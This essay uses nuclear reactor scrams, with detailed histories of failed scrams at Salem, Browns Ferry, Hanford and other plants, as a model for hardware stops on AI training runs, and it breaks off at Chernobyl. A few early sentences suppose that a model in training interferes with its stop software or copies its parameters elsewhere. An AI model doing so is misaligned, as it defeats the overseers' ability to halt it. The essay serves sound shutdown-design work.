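# Reactor scram as a model for a hardware stop on AI training runs

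## How a reactor scram works and what it means to stop a training run

A scram is the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Inside the reactor, neutrons split uranium nuclei, and each split releases more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Control rods contain material that absorbs neutrons, so inserting all of them fully into the core stops this chain reaction. Staff at boiling-water reactors usually call the shutdown a scram, while staff at pressurised-water reactors, the most common kind of power reactor, usually call it a reactor trip.

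In many reactors, current in a coil holds the control rods up, and the rods fall when the current stops, so the last step of a scram needs no electricity. This makes the scram an obvious example to follow in designing a dependable way to halt the training of a large AI model. Software directs the thousands of chips used in a training run, and the stop is meant to work even if that software is faulty or the model in training has found a way to interfere with it. Whether the comparison holds depends on details of both systems.

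### From sensor to falling rod

The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the scram sequence in a pressurised-water reactor, using high pressure in the cooling system as an example. Four sensors measure the pressure, each on its own channel with its own power supply. Each sensor feeds an electronic switch that compares the reading with a setpoint, here 2,385 pounds per square inch. While the reading is below the setpoint, the switch's output keeps a relay contact closed. If the reading rises above it, the output drops to zero and the contact opens.

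One open contact doesn't trip the reactor, because the trip logic requires two channels out of four. A single bad sensor therefore can't block a real trip or cause an unnecessary one. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, from the US advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the same reason for having several sensors and channels.

When a second contact opens, current stops flowing to a small coil that holds a large circuit breaker closed, and the breaker opens. Two such breakers are in series on the line that feeds the rod drives, each with its own complete set of logic, and opening either one cuts power to every drive. Without current, the coils in the drives no longer hold the grippers shut, and the rods drop into the core. A Westinghouse plant has 40 to 60 of these rod assemblies, according to the *Westinghouse RPS System Description*.

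The NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse plants give 2.2 seconds as a model limit for a rod's fall, which individual plants can replace with their own figure. This time runs from when the voltage in the gripper coil begins to decay to when the rod enters the dashpot, which cushions the end of its fall. After removing the reactor's head, plant staff must time every rod this way before restarting. Fission power drops steeply as the rods go in, then falls more slowly because a small fraction of neutrons arrive late, from the decay of fission products. After a long period at steady power, radioactive decay still produces about 7% of the reactor's former heat just after shutdown. Control rods can't stop this decay, so cooling has to continue.

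The *trigger* is the person, sensor or program that decides a stop is needed. The *stop path* is every part that must work between that decision and the stop. In a reactor, it consists of relays, breakers, coils, grippers and a clear channel for the rods to fall through. A reactor has many triggers. The *Westinghouse RPS System Description* lists sixteen representative ones, from high neutron flux to low coolant flow to a turbine trip, and operators also have manual switches. All of them act through the same breakers and rods, so a fault there can defeat every trigger at once.

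Three other features of the Westinghouse design matter for the comparison with AI. The first is that the protection system is independent of the control system, which runs the plant from day to day. The control system uses some of the protection system's measurements, but it gets them through isolation amplifiers, which pass signals in only one direction. A short circuit in the control system therefore does not disturb the protection system, and a malfunction in the equipment that moves the rods in normal operation should not be able to prevent a trip.

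Technicians can test most of the protection system in overlapping segments while the reactor runs. Before testing a main breaker, they close a bypass breaker around it, and an interlock trips both bypass breakers open if anyone tries to close them together. But they can't test the manual trip switch at power without tripping the reactor, and they have to wait for a shutdown to measure full control rod drop times. In general, it is hard to test a whole stop path without stopping the system it is meant to stop.

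The third is how much safety depends on the system. In the risk assessments that the NRC manual cites, failure of the protection system figured in only 6.3% of the core-damage risk at the Surry plant and 1.3% at Sequoyah. These shares are small because the system is reliable. The same assessments give a "risk achievement factor", the factor by which the risk of core damage would grow if the system were assumed not to work. It is 1,300 at Surry and 450 at Sequoyah.

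### Rods that water pushes up

Gravity can insert the rods only where they hang above the core. In a boiling-water reactor they enter from below, so gravity would pull them out. Idaho National Laboratory's *General Electric RPS System Description* explains the hydraulic system these plants use instead. Each of the 120 to 190 rods sits on a piston with its own tank of pressurised water. Air pressure keeps the tank's scram valves shut, and a pair of small electrical pilot valves maintains that pressure. When both pilot valves lose current, the air escapes, the scram valves open, and the stored water drives the piston and its rod up into the core. If only the outlet valve opens, the reactor's own pressure can still push the rod in, but more slowly.

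Unlike a falling rod, this arrangement depends on having room for the water above each piston. During a scram, that water goes into a shared pipe and tank called the scram discharge volume. If the volume were already full, none of the rods would go in, so level switches trip the reactor while there is still room.

So only some reactors use gravity to drive a scram. Both designs store energy in advance, in a raised weight or a pressurised tank, and use an electric current to hold it back. Both designs can fail. Lochbaum (2018), in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, recounts failed scrams in a boiling-water reactor at Browns Ferry in 1980 and a pressurised-water reactor at Salem in 1983.

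### Losing power or needing it

Engineers call a design *de-energise-to-trip* if losing power or a signal causes the stop, and *energise-to-trip* if the stop requires power or a signal. The main scram is de-energise-to-trip in both kinds of reactor. A cut wire, a dead supply and a deliberate command all have the same effect on a coil, which is to cut off its current. The NRC manual describes loss of input power as the protection system's most likely failure, and the design makes that failure lead to a safe or at least acceptable state.

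Tripping the reactor by removing current can cause false trips, since any interruption of the current has the same effect. Where an unwanted action would itself be a nuisance or a hazard, designers often require current to trigger it instead. The Westinghouse protection system, for example, trips the reactor by removing current but starts emergency equipment, such as pumps and valves, by supplying current to a set of relays.

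Plants also combine devices that act on losing power with devices that act on receiving it. Each Westinghouse trip breaker has one coil that opens it on losing power and a second, the shunt trip coil, that opens it on receiving power. In the General Electric design, two backup valves, which need electricity to work, can bleed the air from all the rods' scram valves together. A backup that fails in a different way from the main device is worth having, even if it is the theoretically inferior type. It does not protect against every failure, because neither coil can open a breaker whose moving parts have seized.

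### What "passive" covers

People often describe a scram as passive, but the word can suggest more than it should. *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), drafted by consultants for the International Atomic Energy Agency, bases the term on whether a device relies on power, signals or forces from outside itself. It grades passive devices from A to D. Category A devices, such as the metal cladding around nuclear fuel, have no moving parts or moving fluid. In category B, a fluid moves, as when water circulates by natural convection. Category C adds moving mechanical parts, such as a check valve or a spring-loaded relief valve, but still uses no outside signal.

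The scram belongs to Category D, the borderline case, in which an outside signal may start a process that then runs by itself. The IAEA calls this "passive execution/active initiation", and its examples include shutdown systems with control rods driven by gravity or static pressure and released by fail-safe trip logic. The energy must come from a store, such as a battery or a compressed fluid, rather than from running machinery.

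Category D also excludes manual initiation. In the world's first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, a safety rod hung from a rope, and a physicist, Norman Hilberry, stood by with an axe. Gravity would have dropped the rod into the reactor once the rope was cut, but someone had to decide to cut it. By the IAEA's criteria that is not a passive system, and neither is a modern reactor's scram button considered by itself. An AI stop that requires an executive to press a button would fall outside the category for the same reason, however simple its machinery.

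For AI, it is useful to distinguish the decision to stop a training run from the mechanism that carries it out. A *non-learned stop* is one carried out without a trained model, whatever triggers it. If an AI monitor raises an alarm that trips a circuit breaker, the stop is still non-learned. However, the stop could fail to happen if the monitor missed the problem.

Passive devices are not necessarily reliable, either. The IAEA says they remain open to mechanical failure, structural failure and "willful human interference". It also says that "fail-safe" has meaning only relative to a stated failure. A hanging rod, for example, is fail-safe against a power cut but not against a bent guide tube.

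### How a training run is organised

Training a large model means adjusting a very large number of numerical values, its parameters, in many small steps. The arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips such as GPUs, which sit several to a server in racks with a fast network between them. A big model does not fit on one accelerator, so groups of them hold a copy between them. At each step every group takes its own share of the data and computes a gradient, which is the direction in parameter space in which the model's error on that share grows fastest. The groups then average their gradients over the network and all take the same small step the opposite way, to reduce the error:

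new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient

Training is usually synchronous, so no group can start the next step until the average is ready. If one server fails, the rest soon sit idle.

When a training run uses thousands of servers, something often breaks, so operators build their systems to recover from failures. A program called the scheduler starts and ends jobs and assigns servers to them. The training job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which training can resume: the parameters, the optimiser's running totals and the place reached in the data. When a server fails, supervising software can replace it with a spare and resume training from the last checkpoint, often before anyone notices.

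Reactor designers want a fault to end in a shutdown, but designers of training clusters want it to end in a restart, because idle accelerators are expensive. If the supervising software classifies a stop as an ordinary breakdown, it may restart the run within a few minutes. An effective stop therefore has to be a *latched stop*, one that holds until a person deliberately resets it.

Some training is less tightly coupled. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks, some machines run copies of the model to produce the attempts while others compute updates to its parameters. Halting only the updates would freeze the parameters but leave the copies running, possibly with access to tools or a network. Such a run has stopped only when both groups of machines have stopped.

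### Three levels of stop

One can stop a run at the level of the job, of the chip or server, or of the electrical supply.

Stopping the *job* is the everyday method. An engineer or a program tells the scheduler to end the run, the processes exit, and the machines stay on, ready for other work. This causes little disruption, affects only the chosen job, and leaves time to save a checkpoint first. But it is effectively energise-to-trip, because a message has to leave someone's terminal, cross a network and reach software that still works as intended. If the message is lost, the job continues. Every part of this stop path is software or depends on software, possibly the same software whose behaviour prompted the stop.

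At the level of the *chip or server*, staff can use out-of-band management, a separate controller and network that switch servers on and off without using their operating system. This method does not rely on the training software, but it depends on its own firmware and network. Some researchers would go further and build the off-switch into the accelerator, so that it works only while it keeps receiving permission. This design is fail-closed, meaning that work stops if the authorising service disappears. It is the closest equivalent in computing to a coil losing its current, and it has the same drawback: an outage of the authorising service would cause a false trip.

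The *electrical supply* is the bluntest level at which to stop a run, and the one closest to a scram. In one respect a cluster is easier to stop than a reactor, because an accelerator stops computing when it loses electricity, whereas a reactor core makes its own energy and has to be stopped by inserting rods that absorb neutrons. But data centres have batteries and generators to keep the electricity on when the supply fails.

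A scram and a training stop also differ in how fast they need to be. A reactor's core can be damaged very quickly when something goes wrong, so designers measure shutdown time in seconds. A few more training steps will seldom matter much in themselves. A few more minutes could matter a good deal if the model is acting on other computers, and delay matters most if it is copying itself or its parameters elsewhere.

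After any of these stops, the checkpoints are still in storage, and anyone with a copy and enough accelerators can resume the run. Deleting the model would mean finding and erasing every copy. Recalling a model already in use is a further task, because the deployed copies run on other machines, perhaps in other companies' buildings, and cutting power to the training cluster does not stop them. A scram is similarly limited, since it leaves the fuel in the core and operators must still remove the decay heat.

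### Two questions for the evidence

To use the scram design, a cluster would need a stop path whose final step is as simple as a coil losing its current. The training software would have to be unable to reach or reverse it, and staff would have to be able to test it without ruining the training run. Whether this is possible depends on how data centres get their power, what chip designers can build and what AI companies already do.

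Reactor designers assume that a control rod may stick. In its specifications for the Pilgrim boiling-water reactor, for example, the NRC requires that the chain reaction can be shut down with the strongest rod fully withdrawn and all the others in. This one-stuck-rod margin covers the failure of one rod, but not of several at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each rod sticks once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is any time the stop is called for, real or in a test. If rods stick independently, two particular rods will stick together once in 100 million demands. If a single cause, such as corrosion or poor maintenance, is behind every case and affects both rods alike, the figure is closer to once in 10,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Servers in a training cluster tend to share the same controller model and firmware version, so if one server fails to turn off on command,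 the fault could be limited to that machine, or it could be the first sign that none of them will turn off.

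## Scrams that failed in the release mechanism

A control rod that is free to move can still stay out of the core if a part that should release or drive it fails. This happened in the United States at the Hanford N Reactor in 1970, Browns Ferry 3 in 1980 and Salem 1 in 1983. Their designs differed, but all three were meant to scram when the trip circuits lost power (de-energise-to-trip). Official reports describe each failure in detail. The source for a further case, at Kahl in Germany in 1963, is a secondary account by Lochbaum, who does not explain what went wrong. Rods that jam inside the core are a separate problem with different causes.

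### Two stuck latches at Salem

Salem 1, in New Jersey, is a Westinghouse pressurised-water reactor with the usual pair of trip breakers. Opening either one should drop all the rods. Each breaker has two devices that can open it, an undervoltage trip and a shunt trip. Only the undervoltage trip acts when its coil loses current. A small linkage then lifts a bar, which lets the breaker drop open. The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) explains that some plants, including Salem, sent manual trip signals to both devices but automatic signals only to the undervoltage trip.

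Just after midnight on 25 February 1983, the reactor was at 12% power, restarting after refuelling, when the water in one steam generator fell too low. The protection system sent a trip signal to both breakers, but neither opened. About 25 seconds later the operators tripped the reactor by hand, the shunt trips opened the breakers, and all the rods dropped. At first the operators were not sure the automatic signal was genuine. Within about two hours, technicians found that the undervoltage trips in both breakers had failed, which the plant's owner and Westinghouse attributed to excessive friction on a latch lever. The NRC (1983) gave this account in answers to questions from Senator Joseph Biden.

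The same failure had occurred three days earlier, and nobody had noticed. On 22 February, at 20% power, part of the plant's electrical system lost power and the operators lost control of the main feedwater pump. The control room supervisor expected the steam generators to run low on water and ordered a manual trip, which came 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal. The rods dropped, and everyone assumed the automatic system had worked.

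A computer printout of the events and their times showed that the breakers had opened only on the manual signal. Staff used it the next day to check the order of events but did not compare the times. They were focused on the electrical faults, and no procedure required anyone to examine the timing. They restarted the reactor on 23 February with neither breaker able to respond to an automatic signal. They did not go back to the printout and see what had happened until 26 February, after the NRC asked questions.

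Here a successful manual stop concealed the failure of the automatic one. The same kind of failure could go unnoticed in any system with several ways of stopping, including a training cluster, unless its records show which device stopped it and someone checks them.

The problem with the latches was already known. In December 1973 a breaker of the same type failed a routine test at the Robinson plant because of friction in the same linkage. Early the next year Westinghouse advised plants to clean and inspect these breakers, at first every six months, and to lubricate the linkage sparingly with dry or nearly dry molybdenum disulfide. This advice corrected a bulletin from the month before that had suggested a lubricant containing thickened mineral oil, which tends to collect dirt.

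Salem's owner, Public Service Electric and Gas, told the NRC that it had not known of the 1974 advice. It had manuals recommending preventive maintenance on the breakers, but did none from their installation in 1976 until January 1983. A failure at Salem's second reactor prompted it to start. On 6 January 1983 one of that reactor's breakers stuck during a real trip and opened 25 minutes late, though the other breaker had already dropped the rods. The owner blamed dirt and corrosion, and arranged maintenance on Unit 1's breakers as well. The Westinghouse representative who supervised the work did not know of the 1974 advice either, and someone had wrongly classified the job as not safety-related. The breakers passed their tests afterwards, but both failed within weeks.

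Single breakers had also stuck at Connecticut Yankee, Prairie Island and St. Lucie. Each time the second breaker was available to trip the reactor, so the design appeared to be coping with a random fault. But both breakers had the same latch and received the same maintenance, so the second gave good protection against a chance defect in the first but very little against neglect, which could affect both.

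The NRC's *Issue 75*, a later summary, attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance. *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough* (Lochbaum, 2015), a secondary account, attributes them more specifically to lubricant that had become more like glue and to staff swapping parts of slightly different sizes between breakers.

Because the reactor was at low power both times, neither failure put the public in serious danger. At full power, with all feedwater lost, the operators would have had less time to act. The NRC estimated that a manual trip within 30 seconds would have prevented any appreciable heating. After about a minute and a half, pressure could have passed 3,200 pounds per square inch, making permanent damage to the emergency cooling valves more likely. That estimate assumes the turbine kept running. If the operators had shut it down after 30 seconds, as their procedures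 required, pressure would have peaked at about 2,700 pounds per square inch, with little or no damage to the fuel.

The operators could also have dropped the rods without the trip breakers, by switching off the two motor-generator sets that supply current to the rod drives. Salem's procedures called for doing this at a local panel two floors below the control room, about a minute away. The operators could have cut the supply to the motor-generator sets from the control room, but the procedures did not include this step until after the event.

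The NRC proposed a fine of $850,000. It told plants with similar breakers to test the undervoltage trip independently of the shunt trip, because a test that operates both together cannot show that each one works. According to Houston's *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, Salem's owner proposed to test every undervoltage coil every 31 days. The NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 83-04* (March 1983) reported that undervoltage trips had also failed in tests of General Electric breakers, so the weakness affected more than one make.

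The main hardware change was to connect the automatic scram signal to the shunt trip as well, which uses an energise-to-trip coil. The NRC's *Issue 115* says this significantly increased reliability.

### Water with nowhere to go at Browns Ferry

At Browns Ferry 3, a boiling-water reactor in Alabama, the failure was further along the stop path. On 28 June 1980, operators were shutting the reactor down to repair its feedwater system and scrammed it by hand, as the routine procedure required. The reactor was at about 30% power according to the NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980), or about 36% according to the NRC's later *Issue 41*. Of the 185 control rods, 76 did not go fully in, all of them on the east side of the core. Many of those had hardly moved, according to Lochbaum's *Fission Stories #107* (2012), a secondary account.

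The scram discharge volume receives the water from above the pistons. The operators bypassed its high-water trip, let it drain briefly and scrammed again. All the stuck rods moved inward, but 59 were still partly out. After another short drain and a third scram, 47 were still partly out. The operators then let the volume drain for longer. When they returned the reset switch to normal, the high water level set off an automatic scram, and the remaining rods went in.

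The sequence took about 15 minutes. The NRC does not say how the time was divided, and Lochbaum's accounts differ on whether the second attempt came two or six minutes after the first.

Water already standing in the east-side discharge pipes caused the failure. These pipes soon filled during the first scram, and pressure built up above the pistons until it stopped the rods. The west-side rods went in normally because their separate pipes had room. Each rod had its own drive, but about half of the rods depended on there being room in the same pipes.

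Level switches should have tripped the reactor before the water could accumulate, but they were in a separate, lower tank, joined to the discharge pipes by a long pipe. The NRC found that at many plants this pipe restricted the flow more than the tank's drain did. Water could therefore back up in the discharge pipes and take up the space needed for a scram, while the tank drained as fast as it filled and the switches did not trip.

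Nobody established for certain why the water was there. The NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 80-17 Supplement No. 1* (1980) gives a blockage in the vent or drain as the best estimate, but Lochbaum writes that no one ever found a plug. About 40% of the rods had failed to go in fully, yet an NRC inspection of about 300 inspector-hours on site found no violations. In this respect Browns Ferry is more worrying than Salem, where years of neglect were an obvious explanation.

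The NRC ordered operating plants of this type to check their discharge volumes for water within three days. Within 20 days, each plant had to perform one manual and one automatic scram at normal operating temperature and pressure, with more than half the rods fully withdrawn. During each scram, it had to measure how long the rods took to insert and the discharge volume took to fill. These scrams tested nearly the whole stop path and required shutting each reactor down twice.

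Follow-up work at other plants uncovered more faults. At Peach Bottom 2 and 3, the backup scram valves had the wrong parts and could not have worked. Two of the four level switches at Hatch 2 were useless because their floats had collapsed. Millstone 1 had an unconnected relay that should have kept operators from resetting a scram in its first ten seconds, before the rods were fully in. A reactor can run normally with any of these faults because it relies on the affected parts only during a scram.

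For the longer term, the NRC called for a better connection between the pipes and the tank, extra level sensors of a different type, and protection for the sensors against rushing water. It imposed new design requirements through orders in January 1981, according to the NRC's *Issue 25*. It also had plants prepare operators for a scram that left many rods out. Operators were to drive the rods in one at a time, repeat the scram and, if conditions grew worse, start the standby liquid control system, which pumps a neutron-absorbing solution into the reactor. Browns Ferry did not need this system in 1980 because the rods went in once the water had drained.

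A fault at Brunswick 2 in February 1981 revealed another weakness of the shared volume. A failed relay contact caused one group of 33 rods to scram repeatedly while the rest stayed out. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 81-16* (1981) notes that water leaks past the seals of rods that have already scrammed and into the discharge volume. At a plant with a poor connection to the level switches, this leakage could fill the volume before the switches responded, leaving no room for water from the other rods. Brunswick had a good connection, and its operator completed the shutdown by hand, but the fault shows how a partial stop can hinder a full one. Something similar could happen in a training cluster if the supervising software responded to a few stopped servers by moving their work to spares.

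### Current from another circuit at Hanford

The N Reactor, at the Hanford site in Washington State, made plutonium for the US government and supplied steam to a power station. The quality assurance manager of Douglas United Nuclear, the contractor that operated the reactor, wrote the official report, *Investigation of N Reactor Scram of September 30, 1970* (Coleman, 1971). It confirms that the control rods failed to go in and that falling balls shut the reactor down.

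The 86 control rods were horizontal, so gravity could not insert them. Each had a store of high-pressure oil, held back by a valve that stayed shut while current flowed through a coil. Cutting the current let the oil drive the rod in. As a backup, 107 hoppers above the core held ceramic balls about a centimetre across, which contained samarium oxide, a neutron absorber. Battery-powered coils held the hopper gates closed. If the coils lost current, the balls fell into vertical channels in the core.

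During a start-up in the early hours of 30 September 1970, rod 59 would not withdraw. A repair would have taken an estimated two to four hours, so the shift manager had the rod pulled out by hand and its selector switch set to "off", which the rules allowed. This setting supplied the rod's coil with current from a second circuit, to hold the rod in place even if the reactor scrammed. Four diodes, which should pass current in only one direction, were meant to keep this second supply from reaching the other rods, but all four had failed and let current through both ways.

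At 5:25 a.m., with the reactor at about a ninth of full power, a cooling pump slowed because the steam turbine driving it had shut down. Scraps of gasket had clogged two strainers that were meant only for the turbine's first few weeks of service and should have been removed years before. Water flow dropped, the protection system signalled a scram, and both scram breakers opened as designed. But current from rod 59's second supply ran backwards through the failed diodes into the shared wiring and kept every coil energised. All 56 rods that were fully or partly out stayed where they were.

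Another circuit timed the rods and released the balls if too many rods took longer than 1.5 seconds to get three-quarters of the way in. The first hopper gate opened about 1.7 seconds after the scram signal, and the balls shut the reactor down less than two seconds later than the rods would have. Of the 106 hoppers in service, 105 emptied.

Investigators found the rod coils still warm and measured about 10 amperes flowing through the second supply, below the 12.5 amperes needed to trip its own breaker. They drove most of the rods in with the ordinary controls but left six out for a test. When they unplugged rod 59's diodes, all six moved rapidly into the core. They then found that rod 38's four diodes had also failed, and they reproduced the fault by setting that rod to "off".

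A single slip during maintenance, which briefly shorted the coil's wires together, probably destroyed all four diodes in the series. Any one of them should have been enough to block the current, but laboratory tests showed that such a short could destroy all four before a circuit breaker opened. During the investigation, an electrician shorted the wires in the same way with a screwdriver, though the diodes were not in place at the time. The damage could have happened at any time since the reactor started up in 1963, because no procedure required anyone to check the diodes.

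Ordinary scram tests did not find the fault either. All the rods had gone in during a routine check a few days before, and three chosen at random passed another test just before start-up. Failed diodes did no harm unless their rod was set to "off", so a test under any other condition would have missed them. Coleman concluded that the plant had no test that ran a safety system from its sensors to its final output. The same investigation found eight blocked pressure-sensing lines in the system for containing a radioactive release, seven of them wrapped in electrical tape that had probably been there since before the reactor first ran.

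Before restarting, the contractor installed a key-operated switch to isolate the second supply and a voltmeter to reveal any stray voltage. It also banned the "off" setting while the reactor was running. The investigators also recommended checking the diodes every year. Engineers had considered a much simpler protection, a breaker of one or two amperes on the second supply, which would have opened if that supply had to feed all the coils. They rejected the breaker because they wanted the supply to be reliable.

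A de-energise-to-trip design works only if opening the breaker removes the current. At Hanford it did not, because a second source that the designers believed they had isolated was still supplying current. A data centre's batteries and generators are also second sources, so this is the most directly relevant of the three failures to stopping a training run by cutting its power.

### The case for a second kind of shutdown

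In each of these events, a scram based on a sound principle failed because of an ordinary part or a little unwanted water. The recoveries differed more. At Salem, a person pressed a button that activated a different coil. At Browns Ferry, the operators spent about 15 minutes getting the original mechanism to work. Hanford was the only event in which a separate system completed the shutdown automatically, and its recovery was by far the fastest.

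The balls had their own absorber, channels, driving force and power supply. It was just as important that they fell because the rods had not arrived, whatever the state of the breakers. Two other automatic triggers, based on reactor power, would have been slower. One acted after five seconds, but only above about 1,000 megawatts of heat, and the reactor was at 450. The other waited five minutes. A training cluster could apply the same idea by measuring whether the accelerators had stopped, for instance from their power draw, and cutting their supply by another route if they had not.

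American regulators had considered requiring a second system long before Salem. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to their advisory committee on reactor safety, warned that a common-cause failure could prevent a scram. In 1973 the regulatory staff proposed that future plants should have an additional shutdown system, separate from the first and different in kind. The NRC's *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978) sets out the reasoning. Scram systems had to be extraordinarily reliable, because reactors needed to scram fairly often and there would be more and more of them. The report does not treat the existing systems as unreliable, but it expresses doubt that a single system, open to multiple failures from one cause, could reach the required level, or that anyone could demonstrate that it had.

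The industry replied that a failed scram was too unlikely to design for and that the proposed changes cost too much. By 1978 the NRC staff had given up on requiring a second system, partly because "no completely acceptable design has been proposed". They preferred equipment that would limit the damage if a scram failed. By 1983, for Westinghouse reactors, this meant automatically starting the backup feedwater and shutting down the turbine, using a different set of circuits. The NRC adopted a rule on failed scrams in 1984.

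After Salem, an NRC task force again recommended a different kind of scram system, this time for Westinghouse reactors. According to the NRC minutes, W. Kerr asked at a meeting of the advisory committee in June 1983 how that would fix a failure the task force blamed on poor maintenance and management. The question was fair, because a badly run plant can neglect two systems as easily as one. Even at Hanford, the one hopper that failed to empty did so because a small steel ball had dropped out of its latch during maintenance that summer. The backup also had a weakness that the rods did not. The hoppers released their balls only if two circuits both lost current, so a single circuit stuck on could have disabled the backup.

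Still, of the two maintenance errors at Hanford, one probably destroyed the diodes and so disabled every rod, while the other disabled one of the backup's 106 hoppers. At Salem, the same neglect affected two identical latches, and both stuck. A second system of a different kind makes it less likely that one mistake will disable everything, though it doesn't fix bad maintenance. By that reasoning, a cluster gains considerably more from a breaker on its electricity supply than from a second management controller with the same firmware as the first, which adds little, as long as no battery or other source keeps the servers running after the breaker opens.

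## Control rods jammed by earthquakes and deformed cores

After its drive releases it, a control rod must travel the height of the core, about four metres, through tubes barely wider than the rod. If a tube is bent or blocked, the rod can stop short even though every relay, breaker and coil has worked. Better latches or drains, the remedies for Salem and Browns Ferry, would not prevent this.

### What slows a falling rod

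In a pressurised-water reactor, each control rod assembly is a cluster of thin rods joined at the top. They slide into guide tubes inside a fuel assembly, a tall bundle of fuel rods that spacer grids hold in position. Stabel, Fuchs and Kim, in *Influence of seismic excitation on the drop time of control assemblies*, describe the forces on the cluster as it falls. Its weight pulls it down, while the coolant flow and friction with the surrounding parts resist it:

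net downward force = weight − water resistance − friction

Water resistance grows with speed, so the cluster soon stops accelerating. Near the bottom, the guide tubes narrow to form the dashpot, where trapped water acts as a brake. Friction depends on how hard the rods press sideways against their surroundings:

friction = coefficient of friction × sideways force

In a straight tube, the sideways force on the rod is small. A bent tube bends the rod, which presses back against the wall. If the friction is large enough to cancel the rod's weight, the rod stops. This is most likely in the dashpot, where the clearance is smallest and the rod has already lost most of its speed.

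In an earthquake, the rods and their surroundings knock together, and each knock adds a brief burst of friction. Stabel and colleagues, who worked for the German reactor builder Kraftwerk Union, calculated the total delay by adding up these bursts. They found that the hardness of the surfaces did not affect the delay, because harder surfaces produce stronger but shorter knocks.

To check the calculation, they pushed the top of a drive mechanism sideways and dropped a control assembly from it. Holding the top 70 mm out of line throughout the drop added 0.25 seconds to the fall. When they let go at the start of the drop, so that the mechanism swung freely, they measured no delay. Letting it swing from 120 mm added 0.11 seconds. In these tests, holding the mechanism out of line delayed the drop more than letting it swing. With a friction coefficient high enough to cover every measured delay,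 the model gave delays of 0.57 and 0.32 seconds for two sample earthquakes.

### Rods that stopped in heavily used fuel

Fuel can also deform gradually, without any accident. The NRC's *Bulletin 96-01* (1996) describes three events within about two months, all involving Westinghouse fuel.

On 18 December 1995, an electrical fault tripped South Texas 1 from full power. Three control rods stopped six steps (about 10 centimetres) from the bottom. One drifted the rest of the way within an hour, and operators later drove in the other two. In a later test, the same three rods and a fourth stopped at the same height.

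On 30 January 1996, operators at Wolf Creek, in Kansas, scrammed the reactor by hand from 80% power. Five of its 53 rods stopped between 10 and 29 centimetres from the bottom. All five eventually drifted in, the last after 78 minutes. Meanwhile, the operators injected boron, which absorbs neutrons, into the cooling water. In later tests with the reactor cold, eight rods failed to go fully in. Seven stopped in the dashpot. The eighth stopped about 1.4 metres from the bottom, crept down almost another metre over two hours, and then had to be driven in.

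The third event, at North Anna in Virginia, showed that the fault was in the fuel. On 21 February 1996, staff were moving control rod assemblies between fuel assemblies in the storage pool. Two new control rod assemblies stuck in used fuel assemblies, and staff had to pull them free with a crane hoist. The same two then moved freely in other fuel, but a different control rod assembly bound in both of the original fuel assemblies.

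Further measurements at North Anna showed that drag increased with burnup, the energy fuel has produced per tonne of uranium, and rose markedly above 45,000 megawatt-days per tonne. Both of North Anna's suspect fuel assemblies were above that level, as were those holding the affected rods at Wolf Creek. At South Texas, which used longer fuel with a longer dashpot, the affected assemblies were above 42,880. The bulletin does not explain how heavy use had changed the fuel.

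North Anna's rods would not come out, which is the opposite of a failed scram. A rod stuck fully in the core helps keep the reactor shut down, so it is mainly an inconvenience, and including such cases in a count of stuck rods would overstate the danger. But fuel that jams a rod on its way out may also jam one on its way in, so these cases can still be a useful warning.

The incomplete scrams were not dangerous in themselves. Most of the rods were almost fully in, and the NRC reported that the reactors had kept an adequate shutdown margin. Its concern was that these events might be early signs of worse ones, and the rod that stopped 1.4 metres short of full insertion at Wolf Creek justified that concern.

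Routine testing could easily have missed the problem, because the standard drop times at South Texas, which are measured only to the dashpot, showed no significant change. A better sign was how the rods bounced. A rod normally bounces slightly when the spring at its hub hits the fuel assembly, but the affected rods at South Texas did not. A missing or weak bounce also revealed extra drag in rods that still inserted fully. One such rod at the plant's second reactor did not bounce, and several at Wolf Creek bounced less than expected.

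The NRC asked plants of this design to measure rod drop times and bounces during their 1996 shutdowns, and to measure drag where the reactor head was off. They also had to confirm after every trip that all the rods had gone fully in. A cluster operator could similarly record how long each server takes to stop, as well as whether it stops. A gradual increase in that time might reveal a fault before a server failed to stop.

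### A loose ring at Belleville

The obstruction at Belleville 2, in France, was above the core. Each rod's drive shaft passes through the reactor head inside a steel tube called a thermal sleeve, which protects the head from sudden temperature changes and guides the shaft into place when staff fit the head. A flange at the top of the sleeve rests loosely on a ledge. *Predicting the Impact of CRDM Thermal Sleeve Wear* (Rudland, Cumblidge and colleagues, 2019) explains that moving water makes the sleeve turn and rub against the ledge, which can wear through the flange over many years. The sleeve then drops, leaving a loose metal ring behind.

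In December 2017, during tests before a restart, Belleville's operators had trouble moving one rod into the core. They freed it by working it up and down, but in the drop test that followed, the ring blocked it before it was fully in.

Engineers already knew about this kind of wear. In 2014 a sleeve had fallen from the head of an American reactor, at a position without a control rod. Westinghouse then advised that the leftover ring would stay trapped or slowly wear away to fine debris, and that the safety significance was low. It suggested waiting for the equivalent of 25 years at full power before first inspecting for flange wear. At Belleville, the ring instead stopped a rod.

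The 2018 annual report of ASN, the French nuclear regulator, lists such blockages at Saint-Alban 2 in November 2017, at Belleville 2 on two dates that December, and at Nogent 1 in August 2018. However, *Déclaration d’un événement de niveau 1 (échelle INES)* (2018), from the plants' owner, EDF, reports similar wear at Saint-Alban but no blocked rod.

The two countries differed over how likely several rods were to jam at the same time. Westinghouse did not consider it credible that two rings would jam two rods before the next inspection, but gave no calculation to support this. American regulators made their own calculations and judged the risk low. They also reviewed inspections at ten of the sixteen most susceptible reactors, where the highest wear rate was about a quarter of the French maximum. ASN was more cautious, and asked EDF to drop-test the rods every month at the 1,300-megawatt reactors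 it had not yet inspected and to make sure that each reactor could scram even with several rods blocked.

ASN's caution seems reasonable, because the sleeves in one reactor are of similar age and sit in the same moving water. In some of the American plants, wear was greatest near the centre of the head, so neighbouring sleeves might fail at around the same time. Staff can detect this wear years before a sleeve breaks by removing the head and using a laser to measure how far each sleeve has sunk.

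### A scram that first raised the power at Chernobyl

The control rods in Chernobyl's fourth reactor had two separate problems on 26 April 1986. When the operators pressed the scram button, the first movement of the rods probably increased the power. The rods then stopped before reaching the bottom.

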